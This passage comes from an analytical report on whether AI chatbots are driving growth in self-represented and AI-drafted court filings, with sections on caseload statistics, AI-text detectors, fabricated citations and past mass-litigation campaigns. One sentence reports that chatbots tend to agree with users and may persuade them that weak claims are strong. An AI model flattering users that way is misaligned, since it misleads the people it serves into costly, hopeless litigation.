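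Each petitioner had a delayed application of their own, so this was dispersed use. But shared instructions brought one court 25 times its normal load of such cases. A principal who wanted to burden a court could also try publishing instructions and letting other people file, and would then need no lawyer to sign anything.

### More activity inside each case

Shah and Levy also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries from the 54 federal districts, out of 94, that publish complete data. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per case had risen from 16.9 to 23.3.

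Total entries rose to 2.58 times their earlier level, while entries per case rose to 1.38 times theirs. Each court therefore had about 1.87 times as many self-represented cases (2.58 ÷ 1.38), which is fairly close to the increase in filing counts, which were 1.79 times their earlier average in fiscal 2025. About two-thirds of the growth in entries came from more cases and about one-third from more entries per case.

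Self-represented cases per court grew about 1.9-fold in the simple group and 1.8-fold in the complex group, though the complex group includes Vermont's immigration petitions, which may account for a good part of its growth. The groups differed more in activity per case, which rose by 48 percent in simple cases and hardly at all in complex ones.

Lawyers are filing more as well. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Zhang and colleagues found 21 percent more of these cases in fiscal 2025 than in 2022, but 3 percent fewer than in 2019. Self-represented cases were up 62 percent from 2019.

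A rough estimate, combining these counts with Shah and Levy's entries per case, is that represented cases produced about 770,000 more entries in 2025 than in 2019, and self-represented cases about 530,000 more. The estimate applies rates from 54 districts to case counts from 89, so the ranking of the two figures is much more reliable than their sizes. Most of the additional activity seems to come from cases with lawyers on both sides, although public discussion has focused on people without lawyers. Nobody has shown that AI is the reason lawyers file more.

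Docket entries also measure work imperfectly. An entry can be a long motion or a one-line scheduling order, and it may come from the opponent or the judge. A 38 percent rise in entries per case therefore need not mean that a judge spends 38 percent more time on each case.

### Closure times and outcomes

If courts were overloaded, cases should take longer to close, and so far they have not. Shah and Levy measured the share of self-represented cases that closed within 180 days of filing, counting only cases filed at least 180 days earlier. Without that restriction, recent cases would seem to close quickly, because the slow ones are still open. The share for 2023 to 2025 was within the normal range for 2015 to 2019. Windows of 90 and 365 days gave much the same result.

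Outcomes also changed little. Among self-represented cases that closed within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, and losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Self-represented parties clearly won less than 1 percent of the cases in both periods. Overall, this mix did not worsen, as it should have if easier drafting mostly attracted hopeless claims, although complaints that software flags as AI-written do fare worse than others. Because there were about twice as many cases, the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. Many of those people presumably got something they would not have got without suing.

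One possible explanation for how the courts kept pace is that they had spare capacity. Self-represented cases were initially a small part of the docket, so total civil filings in 2025 were only 14.4 percent above their earlier average. In the simple queue described earlier, that increase would still take a court from 80 to about 92 percent of capacity and nearly triple its backlog, so a court that shows no delay was probably well below capacity.

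The other explanation is that judges spend less time on each case, as Arbel warned they might. A judge who skimmed twice as many complaints and dismissed the usual proportion would produce the same statistics. The records are consistent with both explanations, but they rule out a general slowdown in self-represented cases up to 2025.

### Are prisoners a fair comparison?

Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers have no obvious group of unaffected litigants to use as a comparison. Shah and Levy therefore claim only that the rise is hard to explain without AI. Zhang and colleagues went further by using a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Their comparison group is prisoners, who generally have little access to chatbots.

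For each of 89 districts, researchers calculated the change in the self-represented share since fiscal 2022 among non-prisoners and subtracted the change among prisoners. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in how clerks record cases. The remaining difference was 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025.

The last figure is larger than the actual rise among non-prisoners, which was 5.2 points, because the prisoners' share fell slightly. It had been falling by about 0.2 points a year for a decade, and adjusting for the earlier trend gives an estimate of 5.7 points for 2025. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with false starting dates between 2008 and 2020. These produced three-year changes of between −1.7 and +2.4 points, compared with +4.6 points for 2023 to 2025, so the recent rise is well outside the normal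 variation.

Prisoners are a good comparison group for changes inside the courthouse but a poor one for changes in the economy, because they don't fall behind on car loans or get passed over for promotion. If tighter household budgets pushed other people into court without lawyers, prisoners would hardly be affected, and researchers using this method would attribute the whole effect to AI.

Prisoners also represent themselves in about 90 percent of their cases, so that share can't rise much. If some pressure unrelated to AI doubled everyone's odds of suing without a lawyer, the non-prisoner share would rise from 11.6 to 20.8 percent and the prisoner share from 90 to 94.7 percent. The method would show an effect of 4.5 points, even though the pressure on both groups was the same.

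Zhang and colleagues also measured the change in odds instead of percentage points, which avoids this second problem. The odds for non-prisoners rose about 1.7-fold relative to prisoners in 2025, or 1.5-fold after adjusting for the earlier trend, but there was almost no effect in 2023 or 2024. The prisoner comparison therefore depends almost entirely on fiscal 2025, when federal policy also changed.

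### Debt, recession and federal enforcement

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the rise in filings that Shah and Levy attribute to AI has older causes. It also criticizes their use of software to detect AI-written text, but the filing counts don't depend on it. The economic and political objections are more serious.

According to the critique, the upward trend began in 2021, well before ChatGPT. The records mostly resolve this objection. In the case-level database, which gives higher shares than the yearly filing tables, the self-represented share dipped during the pandemic, from 14.1 percent in 2019 to 12.5 percent in 2021, and recovered to 14.1 percent in 2022. By 2025 it was 19.9 percent, far higher than the recovery can explain.

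Georgetown Law also points to household debt, which had grown to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers, but that would increase the number of self-represented defendants, which fell. Hardship could also lead people to sue, for instance after they lose a job, but then more of them should qualify for a filing fee waiver. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver dropped from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Applied to his quarterly counts, these shares imply that about three-quarters of the additional plaintiffs did not use a waiver. Debt may have contributed, but it doesn't look like the main cause.

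Self-represented filings also rose around the last big recession, though estimates of the increase differ. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a 42 percent increase between 2008 and 2012, with the self-represented share of filings rising from 10 to 14 percent. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts puts the increase at nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013. In the yearly filing tables that Zhang and colleagues used, the share stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent from 2005 to 2022. A recession can evidently bring more people to court without lawyers, but by either estimate the recent rise is larger and faster, at 86 percent in three years in the districts Zhang and colleagues studied.

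The hardest objection to dismiss is that people may have sued for themselves because federal agencies were less likely to protect them. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost most of its lawyers. The timing and subject matter fit this explanation, since the largest jump came in fiscal 2025 and civil rights cases made up much of it.

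But the share had already risen from 11.4 to 14.5 percent by September 2024, and the new administration took office only in January 2025. More than half of the rise to 16.8 percent therefore happened before the retreat in enforcement could have caused it. No published study separates the effect of AI from that of the retreat in the rest of the rise. The prisoner comparison can't separate them either, because the agencies' work mostly concerned people outside prison.

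AI is still the most likely main cause of the rise. It can explain why the rise began when it did, why it appeared in nearly every state and why plaintiffs account for it. No rival explanation covers all three. But as Tashea points out, nobody has shown that any particular group of these lawsuits would not have been filed without AI.

### US state courts

State courts handle over 90 percent of US civil cases, but their records are much patchier. According to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, the National Center for State Courts counted 11.3 million new civil cases in 2022 and 12.5 million in 2023, with contract disputes driving the growth. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, thought AI might be responsible because she saw nothing in the economy to explain the increase in contract cases.

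It seems doubtful that AI had already brought more than a million new cases to state courts. Credit card debt was growing, and many contract cases are suits to collect it. Filings were also still recovering from the pandemic. In federal court, the self-represented share did not rise in fiscal 2023, as it likely would have if AI were already having such a large effect.

The state figures also matter because frequent filers such as debt collection agencies could be using AI to write their complaints, as Robinson notes. Georgetown Law reports evidence from state courts that corporate filers are doing so, particularly in debt collection. A handful of companies file most of the predatory suits there and aim to win by default, when the defendant never responds. A collector that used AI to sue over debts previously too small to pursue would be a clear example of concentrated use. But a count of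 contract cases doesn't show who used AI or whether it led anyone to file more.

### Employment tribunals in Britain

Britain's employment tribunals are falling behind in a way that US federal courts are not. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that the tribunals received 14,000 claims from individual workers between April and June 2026, 28 percent more than a year earlier, but closed only 6,100, down 6 percent. Open individual claims rose 51 percent to a record 70,000. Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall* puts the average time from claim to closure at 59.6 weeks in April 2026, nearly three months longer than a year before.

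A good part of this backlog would exist without any growth in claims. Judging by the percentages, a year earlier the tribunals were receiving about 10,900 individual claims a quarter and closing about 6,500, so the backlog was already growing by about 4,400 a quarter. It now grows by about 7,900 a quarter, and additional claims account for most of the difference. The ministry estimates that its count of open individual claims is about 3 percent too high, which is much too small an error to affect this conclusion.

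Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that judges have linked the growth in claims to AI. Official statistics can't confirm whether self-represented workers account for the growth, because the Ministry of Justice has suspended its figures on how many claimants have lawyers while it combines two databases. An earlier issue of the ministry's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* put individual claims at their highest level since 2012/13, so claims were evidently about as numerous then, without AI.

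British workers must contact the conciliation service Acas before they can make a claim, and Acas' *Statistical bulletin* shows a 40 percent rise in individual cases between July 2023 and September 2025. Contacting Acas takes little drafting, so easier drafting can't fully explain the rise. Either more people are having disputes at work, or more of them are learning that they have a claim, possibly from a chatbot.

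Benefit appeals were roughly stable from 2022 until autumn 2025, then jumped. By spring 2026 they were 55 percent higher than a year earlier. Immigration appeals rose steeply from late 2023, because the Home Office was working through old asylum claims, and have since fallen. If AI were driving all of these caseloads, they would probably have moved more closely together.

### Australia's Fair Work Commission

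The Fair Work Commission, which hears Australian disputes over dismissal, pay and bullying, provides the closest thing to direct evidence. It received a little above 30,000 applications a year until around 2023, then 40,190 in the year to June 2024 and 44,075 in the year to June 2025, according to Dynamic Business. In the next ten months it received 44,039, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. At that rate the full-year total would be almost 53,000, about 70 percent more than three years earlier.

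Justice Adam Hatcher, president of the Fair Work Commission, said that no development in the labour market explained the increase (QLS Proctor, *FWC issues guidance note on AI use*, 2026). He said "the only reasonable inference" was that increasing use of AI was the principal cause (iTnews, *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*). Preliminary results from the commission's survey of applicants show that between 40 and 50 percent of people bringing dismissal and related claims use AI to prepare them (Shannon and Rothfield, *Drowning in dismissal claims*, 2026).

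If applications have grown by 70 percent, about 41 of every 100 are additional to the old level. If 40 of every 100 applicants use AI, it can explain nearly the whole increase only if none of those 40 would have applied without it. If 50 use AI, it can explain the whole increase only if about four in five of them would not otherwise have applied. AI surely did bring in some new applicants. According to the commission's guidance, as summarised by Wolters Kluwer (2026), it lowers barriers that used to make some people give up before applying. But many others must have used a chatbot to write an application they would have made anyway. AI probably explains a large part of the growth, but it is unlikely to explain all of it unless applicants greatly understate their use.

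Bloomberg Law's *AI is Creating More Work for Australia's Workplace Tribunal* (2026) reports that the tribunal blamed slower service on budget constraints and staffing, as well as AI and a rise in self-representation. Tight budgets make applications harder to handle but don't increase their number.

### Who is filing

Nearly all of this growth seems to come from many separate users, since self-represented litigants are mostly individuals with one dispute each. Shah and Levy's early analysis, which could match people only by surname, suggests that existing filers are suing somewhat more often but that newcomers account for much more of the rise. Cohen-Sasson found that plaintiffs whose complaints looked AI-written were more likely than others to be appearing in his sample for the first time. In Britain, where many workers can bring linked claims against one employer, Thorntons' *Latest Employment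 Tribunal Statistics* shows that linked claims fell by 40 percent in 2025/26 while individual claims rose by 39 percent.

The federal studies also leave out the most striking case of mass filing in their own data. In fiscal 2020, before ChatGPT existed, one Florida district recorded about 196,000 self-represented filings in litigation over 3M earplugs. That was over 1,400 times the district's usual number and more than eight times the normal yearly total for the whole country. The courts could handle the complaints together because they were short forms about the same product. They might be able to combine the solvent manufacturer's sixty lawsuits in a similar way, unless its AI system gave each one different facts and legal grounds.

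Lawsuits by a principal with lawyers would be counted among the represented cases, where filings have hardly grown since 2019 but each case has become busier. Sixty such lawsuits would be enough to exhaust sixty small towns, but at about 0.03 percent of the represented cases filed in fiscal 2025, they would not show in any of these national statistics.

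## Measuring AI-written text in court filings

Case statistics can show that more people are suing, but not whether AI wrote their complaints, so researchers have begun to examine the text. Their estimates for 2026 range from about a fifth of federal complaints to more than a third of complaints in two California counties. Different methods probably explain part of the gap.

### How detectors work

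An *AI-text detector* is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Developers train it on human and machine writing to recognize the words and sentence patterns more common in each. It gives each new text a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which the text counts as AI-written. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags as AI-written, and the *detection rate* is the share of AI-written texts that it catches. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

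Researchers set these thresholds differently. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of AI-generated ideas in long documents, ran its own detectors on 80,000 human-written documents and set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1 percent of them. This fixes the false positive rate for similar documents, but not for a foreclosure complaint. For Pangram, a commercial detector, *IdeaLens* counted a text as AI if its AI-written share plus half its AI-assisted share reached 50 percent. Shah and Levy counted a complaint as AI if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated its contents. A forty-page complaint with two AI-written pages could therefore count as human under the *IdeaLens* rule for Pangram and as AI under Shah and Levy's.

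Legal writing is especially hard to classify as human or AI-written. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, which summarises a November 2026 study called *Detection Objection*, explains that lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat boilerplate, so a detector has less evidence to use. A paragraph asserting that the court has jurisdiction looks much the same whether a lawyer copied it from an old case or a chatbot produced it. Commercial detectors may also have been trained on little legal text.

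Court filings usually reach researchers as PDFs, which may make AI-written text harder to measure. In *SnapJudge* (2026), the detector Pangram 4 caught only 32.4 percent of AI-written mathematical proofs when it received text extracted from PDFs. Extraction removes formatting that helps a detector, and software that reads page images can insert symbols typical of AI into human writing.

### A sample of federal complaints

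Shah and Levy sampled 200 federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026, choosing a random day and then a random case from that day. They removed the header that the courts' filing system adds and ran the rest through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. Sampling error alone means the 2026 figure could be from about 13 to 24 percent, but the rise from 2 flagged complaints in 2023 to 36 in 2026 is far too large to be chance.

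The flagged complaints include AI-written ones that the detector caught and human-written ones that it flagged by mistake, and it also missed some AI-written ones. If both error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The table applies it to the 18 percent figure. A false positive rate of 0.125 percent is the one mistake in 800.

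| Detection rate | False positive rate | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.125% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 32.4% (as with the mathematical proofs) | 0.125% | 55% |

A false positive rate of 5 percent is hard to reconcile with the data, because Pangram would then have flagged about 40 of the 800 older complaints. Its detection rate is much less certain, because the older complaints were written by people and can't show how often it misses AI-written text. Shah and Levy cite a benchmark in which Pangram missed between 0.5 and 3.8 percent of AI-written texts, but Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark did not include legal documents.

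Georgetown Law also cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the writing of non-native English speakers, and a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. Georgetown Law wrongly describes the 1,600 complaints as self-represented filings. Some were filed by lawyers, whose complaints are probably over-represented because lawyers, journalists and legal researchers upload most of the documents in the archive that Shah and Levy used. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share across all complaints is higher than in the sample. The same skew toward lawyers makes the 800 older complaints weak evidence about false positives among immigrants who write their own.

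### The Stanford study of state courts

To measure a detection rate on legal text, researchers need filings that AI certainly helped to write. The Stanford researchers found them in a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, started in April 2025. It lists cases in which judges accuse parties of citing decisions that do not exist, or admonish them for it. Lawyers often misread real cases but seldom invent them, so a made-up citation is strong evidence of AI. The study used nearly 1,000 such filings, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). These filings and a set of control documents form a benchmark called PhantomDocket. Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either failed on these filings or needed extensive tuning.

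The researchers then developed a calibration method called ScoreMix. A detector scores the filings with fabricated citations, the filings from before ChatGPT and the new complaints. ScoreMix estimates what share of the new complaints resemble the fabricated-citation filings more than they resemble the older ones. As a simplified example, suppose the detector gives a high score to 80 percent of the filings with fabricated citations, 5 percent of the older filings and 35 percent of the new complaints. A mix of 40 percent AI-assisted and 60 percent human-written complaints would produce that 35 percent, since 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 5 = 35. The correction formula uses the same reasoning, but ScoreMix takes its error rates from real court filings.

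The percentage of court filings that a detector flags as AI-written means little unless the detector has been calibrated. Stanford HAI reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, depending on its settings. Anyone could therefore have chosen a setting that made AI use look rare or nearly universal.

After calibration, the AI-assisted share of the Santa Clara complaints rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The study covers four state courts, and KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) also gives a figure of more than a third for San Francisco. According to Focal News, the AI-assisted share of complaints filed by self-represented people in Santa Clara rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. The share was about a third for complaints filed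 by lawyers.

These figures imply that lawyers filed most of the AI-assisted complaints. If the overall share in Santa Clara was 40 percent, for example, self-represented people filed about one in six of all complaints, and lawyers filed more than two-thirds of the AI-assisted ones. The figure of more than a third excludes debt-collection cases, where concentrated use is most likely to show up.

Stanford HAI calls its estimates conservative, which seems right. People who submit invented cases have usually not checked the chatbot's output, whereas a careful lawyer who rewrites an AI draft produces something closer to human prose. The comparison is also imperfect because fabricated citations are most likely in briefs that cite many cases, and complaints often cite few. The near-zero result for 2022 is some evidence that the method does not simply react to the style of complaints.

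The Stanford results also suggest that Pangram missed many AI-assisted complaints in the federal sample. If a third of federal complaints were AI-assisted in early 2026, as in Santa Clara, the 18 percent that Pangram flagged would be only about 54 percent of them. Federal and county courts hear different cases, so the real shares may well differ. Detection is also likely to get harder, as the Stanford researchers warn, because developers train models to imitate human style. A future fall in the flagged share might therefore mean only that models write more like people.

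### How flagged complaints fare

Cohen-Sasson built his own measure instead of using a commercial detector. He scored 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and certain other statutory cases on three features that earlier research had linked to AI: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. He flagged a complaint if its average rank on these features was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also met this test, so he counted only the increase in the share flagged. That increase was 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and 4.3 points among complaints on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose. For the freely written complaints, a looser threshold gave 15.4 points and a stricter one gave 10.3.

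The three features increasingly occur together, which suggests that the measure works. The share of complaints with all three rose from 2.1 to 8.3 percent, much more than the small changes in each feature would produce by chance. The flagged share also rose almost in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but this is weaker evidence because most things that grew steadily over those eleven quarters would have done the same.

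The flagged complaints look more professional but do worse. Among freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones have a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the rest. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged cases that had closed and 53.6 percent of the others. Almost 48 percent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant formally answered, compared with 39 percent of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4 percent of clear judgments and the others won 8.4 percent, but the first figure is based on about 3 wins in 47 judgments, too few for a useful comparison.

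This gap could exist even if AI harmed no one's case. Suppose half of the flagged complaints came from people who would have sued anyway, and judges dismissed 53.6 percent of those, the same rate as for unflagged complaints. If the other half would not have been filed without AI, a dismissal rate of 68.6 percent among them would account for the whole difference. That rate would be unsurprising, because people with strong claims had more reason to sue even when drafting was hard, and a better chance of finding a lawyer. Newcomers also made up a larger share of plaintiffs with flagged complaints (79 against 70 percent), which fits this explanation.

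Cohen-Sasson offers two other explanations. Chatbots may add citations and formal language without the specific facts a judge needs to find a claim plausible. They also tend to agree with users, and may convince someone that a weak case is strong. He can't separate these explanations from selection with his data.

Timing may also explain some of the gap. Flagged complaints are concentrated in the most recent years, and the recent cases that have already closed are the ones that ended quickly, often by dismissal. The gap may narrow as slower cases finish. An early dismissal at least takes courts less work than a case that goes on for years.

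### Fabricated citations

Charlotin's database is the best-known record of AI in the courts. According to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), it had passed 1,200 cases by April 2026, about 800 of them from the United States, and the rate was still increasing. Charlotin recalled one day with ten cases from ten different courts. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and that the number rose every year, even though many people had expected newer models and court sanctions to solve the problem. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has also persisted despite judges' standing orders and lawyers' training courses on AI.

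But the database counts only mistakes that judges noticed, and most uses of AI never lead to one. A case enters the database only if a chatbot produces a fake citation, the filer leaves it in, an opponent or judge looks it up, and the judge mentions it in a decision that Charlotin finds. If Pangram's 2025 figure of 10.5 percent holds for the roughly 250,000 non-prisoner civil cases that federal courts receive in a year, about 26,000 complaints contained AI-written text that year. That is more than thirty times the number of US cases in the database, even though the database covers all courts and several years.

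Software does not yet make checking easy. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from briefs and asked five AI models to find them. GPT-5, released in 2025, caught 84.4 percent, but its combined accuracy score of 55 percent implies that only about four in ten of the errors it flagged were real. It also needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt. Litigants without a subscription to a commercial legal database are at a further disadvantage because they can't easily look up the cases.

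The count is also an unreliable guide to trends in AI use. Better models may invent fewer cases, so the number of fabricated citations could fall even as AI-written filings multiply. Well-funded litigants would rarely appear in the database because they can afford to check every citation before filing.

### From AI-written text to AI-driven lawsuits

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show how many lawsuits AI caused. It would count a woman who was going to sue her landlord anyway and asked a chatbot to tidy up her complaint, but miss one who sued because a chatbot told her she had a claim and then wrote the complaint herself. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that many self-represented people use AI in place of internet searches or library visits. That kind of help may leave no trace in the text of a filing.

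Cohen-Sasson's quarterly count of self-represented plaintiffs rose by 54.7 percent after ChatGPT's release, so roughly 35 of every 100 filings since then are additional to the old level. In his sample of complaints, including court forms, the flagged share rose by only 9.8 points. Even if AI caused all of those extra flagged complaints, they would explain less than a third of the growth. Either his measure misses most AI drafting, or chatbots encourage people to sue in ways that don't show in the writing, or AI explains less of the growth than its timing suggests. The 72 percent figure from Santa Clara makes it likely that his measure misses a lot of AI drafting.

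A detector can't measure the merits of a claim either. Ho thinks AI could improve complaints by people with little other access to legal knowledge, though he worries about arguments that cite real cases but that courts still shouldn't trust. Pfefferkorn, who was not involved in the Stanford study, told Focal News that using AI to draft a document "doesn't imply anything about quality".

A detector also cannot distinguish many people each using AI from one party using it many times. It would flag the solvent manufacturer's sixty lawsuits and sixty tenants' answers to eviction suits in the same way. The manufacturer's name on sixty complaints would be a much better clue, but it would not appear there if the manufacturer had paid sixty local businesses to sue in their own names.

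## Cases of litigation used to wear down an opponent or a public body

The best-documented campaigns of mass litigation involved little or no AI. They are still relevant to the claim that AI could overwhelm public institutions, because they otherwise look much like concentrated use of AI. AI would have made the filings cheaper to draft, which would have mattered a good deal in some campaigns and hardly at all in others.

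### The Church of Scientology and the IRS

In 1967 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, withdrew the tax exemption of the main Church of Scientology, arguing that it was a business run for the benefit of its founder, L. Ron Hubbard. The church responded with more than 2,000 lawsuits over the next quarter-century, or about three every two weeks, according to The Seattle Times' *Scientologists' Deal With IRS* (1997). The Los Angeles Times reported that the suits accused the agency of wrongs ranging from harassment to illegally withholding public records. Frantz, who investigated the dispute for The New York Times in 1997, found that the church and its members at one point had more than 50 suits pending, some of them against IRS officials personally. There is no public figure for what the litigation cost the agency, but officials acknowledged to him that the fight had consumed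 extensive resources.

The IRS kept winning in court on the exemption itself. But in October 1991, by the church's account, its leader David Miscavige walked into IRS headquarters without an appointment and got a meeting with the commissioner. The church offered to drop its suits in exchange for exemptions. The commissioner set up a five-member group to negotiate, bypassing the division that normally handles such cases. In June 1992 a federal court again upheld the agency's refusal to exempt a Scientology organisation, but the talks continued. The group eventually decided in the church's favour, and its chairman told the two analysts reviewing the formal applications not to reconsider the substance.

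In October 1993 the IRS granted tax exemptions to about 150 Scientology churches, missions and corporations. The church paid $12.5 million to settle any income, payroll and estate taxes it might have owed from earlier years, and agreed to drop thousands of suits, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Scientology Agreement With IRS Comes to Light* (1998). A church lawyer told MacDonald, who covered the settlement for The Wall Street Journal, that the IRS had once claimed hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps as much as a billion.

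Both sides deny that the lawsuits decided the outcome. A senior IRS official told Frantz that the church had satisfied the negotiators on the merits because it had expelled the members who infiltrated and burgled government offices in the 1970s, its money was going to exempt purposes, and nobody had been getting rich from it since Hubbard's death in 1986. Hubbard's death changed the facts, so the agency might have settled even without the lawsuits. But the church boasted in its own magazine in 1994 that its attack had been "impinging on their resources in a major way", and a tax lawyer who read the agreement for MacDonald concluded that the IRS had wanted "to buy peace".

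The lawsuits very probably got the church its special negotiation, since it could offer to end them. It is much less clear whether they also won it the exemption, and someone who copied only the lawsuits might have got less, because the church applied other kinds of pressure too. Private investigators working for its lawyers looked into the lives of IRS officials, and a whistle-blowers' group that it financed helped bring about congressional hearings in 1989.

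### A SLAPP and the law against it

A *strategic lawsuit against public participation* (SLAPP) is a suit meant to punish or silence someone for speaking out on a public matter or petitioning the government, including by going to court. Hubbard described the idea: "The purpose of the suit is to harass and discourage rather than win."

Two disputes that Frantz recounts suggest that the effect of litigation depends heavily on the target. After Time magazine published a hostile cover story in 1991, the Church of Scientology and one of its members sued for libel. A judge dismissed the church's suit, and the member settled for a corrective paragraph and no money, but the defence cost Time's publisher more than $7 million, which a large publisher can afford. The Cult Awareness Network, a nonprofit critical of Scientology, faced 40 to 50 suits from Scientologists who said it had illegally barred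 them from joining or attending its conventions, and some of them won. A $1.8 million judgment for a young Pentecostal whom a "deprogrammer" had forcibly detained immediately preceded the network's bankruptcy in 1996. His lawyer had also represented many of the Scientologists. This one strong claim seems to have done more damage than dozens of smaller ones, although the earlier suits may have left the network with less money to survive it.

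Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end such suits before the defence becomes expensive. Under California's 1992 law, a defendant can ask the judge at the outset to strike a claim that arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then produce enough evidence to show it could win. The exchange of documents and testimony normally stops until the judge rules, and a defendant who succeeds recovers legal fees.

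The church lost under this law in *Church of Scientology v. Wollersheim* (1996). Larry Wollersheim, a former member, had won $2.5 million from the church, which then sued him to undo the judgment. A California appeals court upheld an order striking the suit. In a passage Frantz quotes, the court criticised the use of "the litigation process to bludgeon the opponent into submission".

Most US states now have anti-SLAPP laws, but their strength varies and federal appeals courts disagree about whether to apply them. Under these laws, courts still test the merits of a claim, but earlier than usual, so a well-supported suit still goes ahead. The solvent manufacturer's sixty lawsuits would probably fall outside the laws because they challenge the towns' bans rather than anything said in favour of them. The laws would more naturally apply to a libel suit against the resident who had campaigned for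 a ban.

### Mass arbitration against DoorDash

Many US companies require workers and customers to take disputes to *arbitration*, a private process in which a paid arbitrator decides instead of a judge. Their contracts usually also forbid class actions, in which many people sue together. Few people bother to arbitrate a small claim alone, so for years these clauses kept most such claims from being heard.

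In 2019 the law firm Keller Lenkner used the arbitration clause against the food delivery company DoorDash by filing thousands of individual claims at once. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Compel Arbitration, Motion to Stay Proceedings* reports that the firm filed 6,250 demands with the American Arbitration Association in August and September on behalf of couriers who said DoorDash should have treated them as employees. Under the association's rules, each courier owed $300 and DoorDash owed $1,900 per claim, so DoorDash owed almost $12 million before an arbitrator had looked at any case.

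DoorDash refused to pay, citing deficiencies in the filings, and the association closed the files. The couriers then went to federal court to enforce the company's contract. In February 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of them. He denied the request of another 869 because their statements did not establish that they had accepted the contract. His order did not decide whether the couriers were employees.

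DoorDash had also been looking for a cheaper forum. In May 2019 its lawyers approached another arbitration body, CPR, about the fees for mass claims. CPR wrote new rules for such claims, exchanging drafts with the lawyers, and DoorDash began giving couriers a contract that named CPR. The company also asked Alsup to wait for a class settlement in state court, worth $39.5 million according to the law firm Stoll Berne. He refused, and said it was hypocritical of DoorDash to resort to the kind of class-wide case it had denied its workers.

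California and the American Arbitration Association also changed the rules. Under a California law in force since January 2020, a company that has not paid its arbitration fees within 30 days of the due date loses its right to insist on arbitration, which made mass filing a stronger threat. The association reduced that threat in January 2024 by charging a business a flat $8,125 to open a mass filing and postponing most of the per-case fees until after a ruling on preliminary disputes. Under those terms, DoorDash's initial bill would have been less than a thousandth of what it was.

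Filing fees normally discourage people from filing in volume, but here the recipient of the demands paid most of the fees, so a large number of filings put financial pressure on it. The weaker side used this tactic, and its claims may well have been good. AI would not have added much, because the demands were nearly identical and already easy to draft. The hard parts were finding thousands of real couriers, documenting their contracts and paying the claimants' share of the fees, which was more than $1.2 million.

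### Debt collection in bulk

Debt collection is the closest example of a few companies routinely filing lawsuits in bulk. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) estimates that US courts received up to 4.7 million debt suits in 2022. The companies that file them are mainly banks and *debt buyers*, which buy unpaid accounts from the original lender and try to collect. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of debt cases brought by each state's ten most frequent filers rose from 64 to 80 percent in Connecticut and from 28 to 47 percent in Indiana. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 and brought 23 percent of 2025 debt cases in the four states with data, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026).

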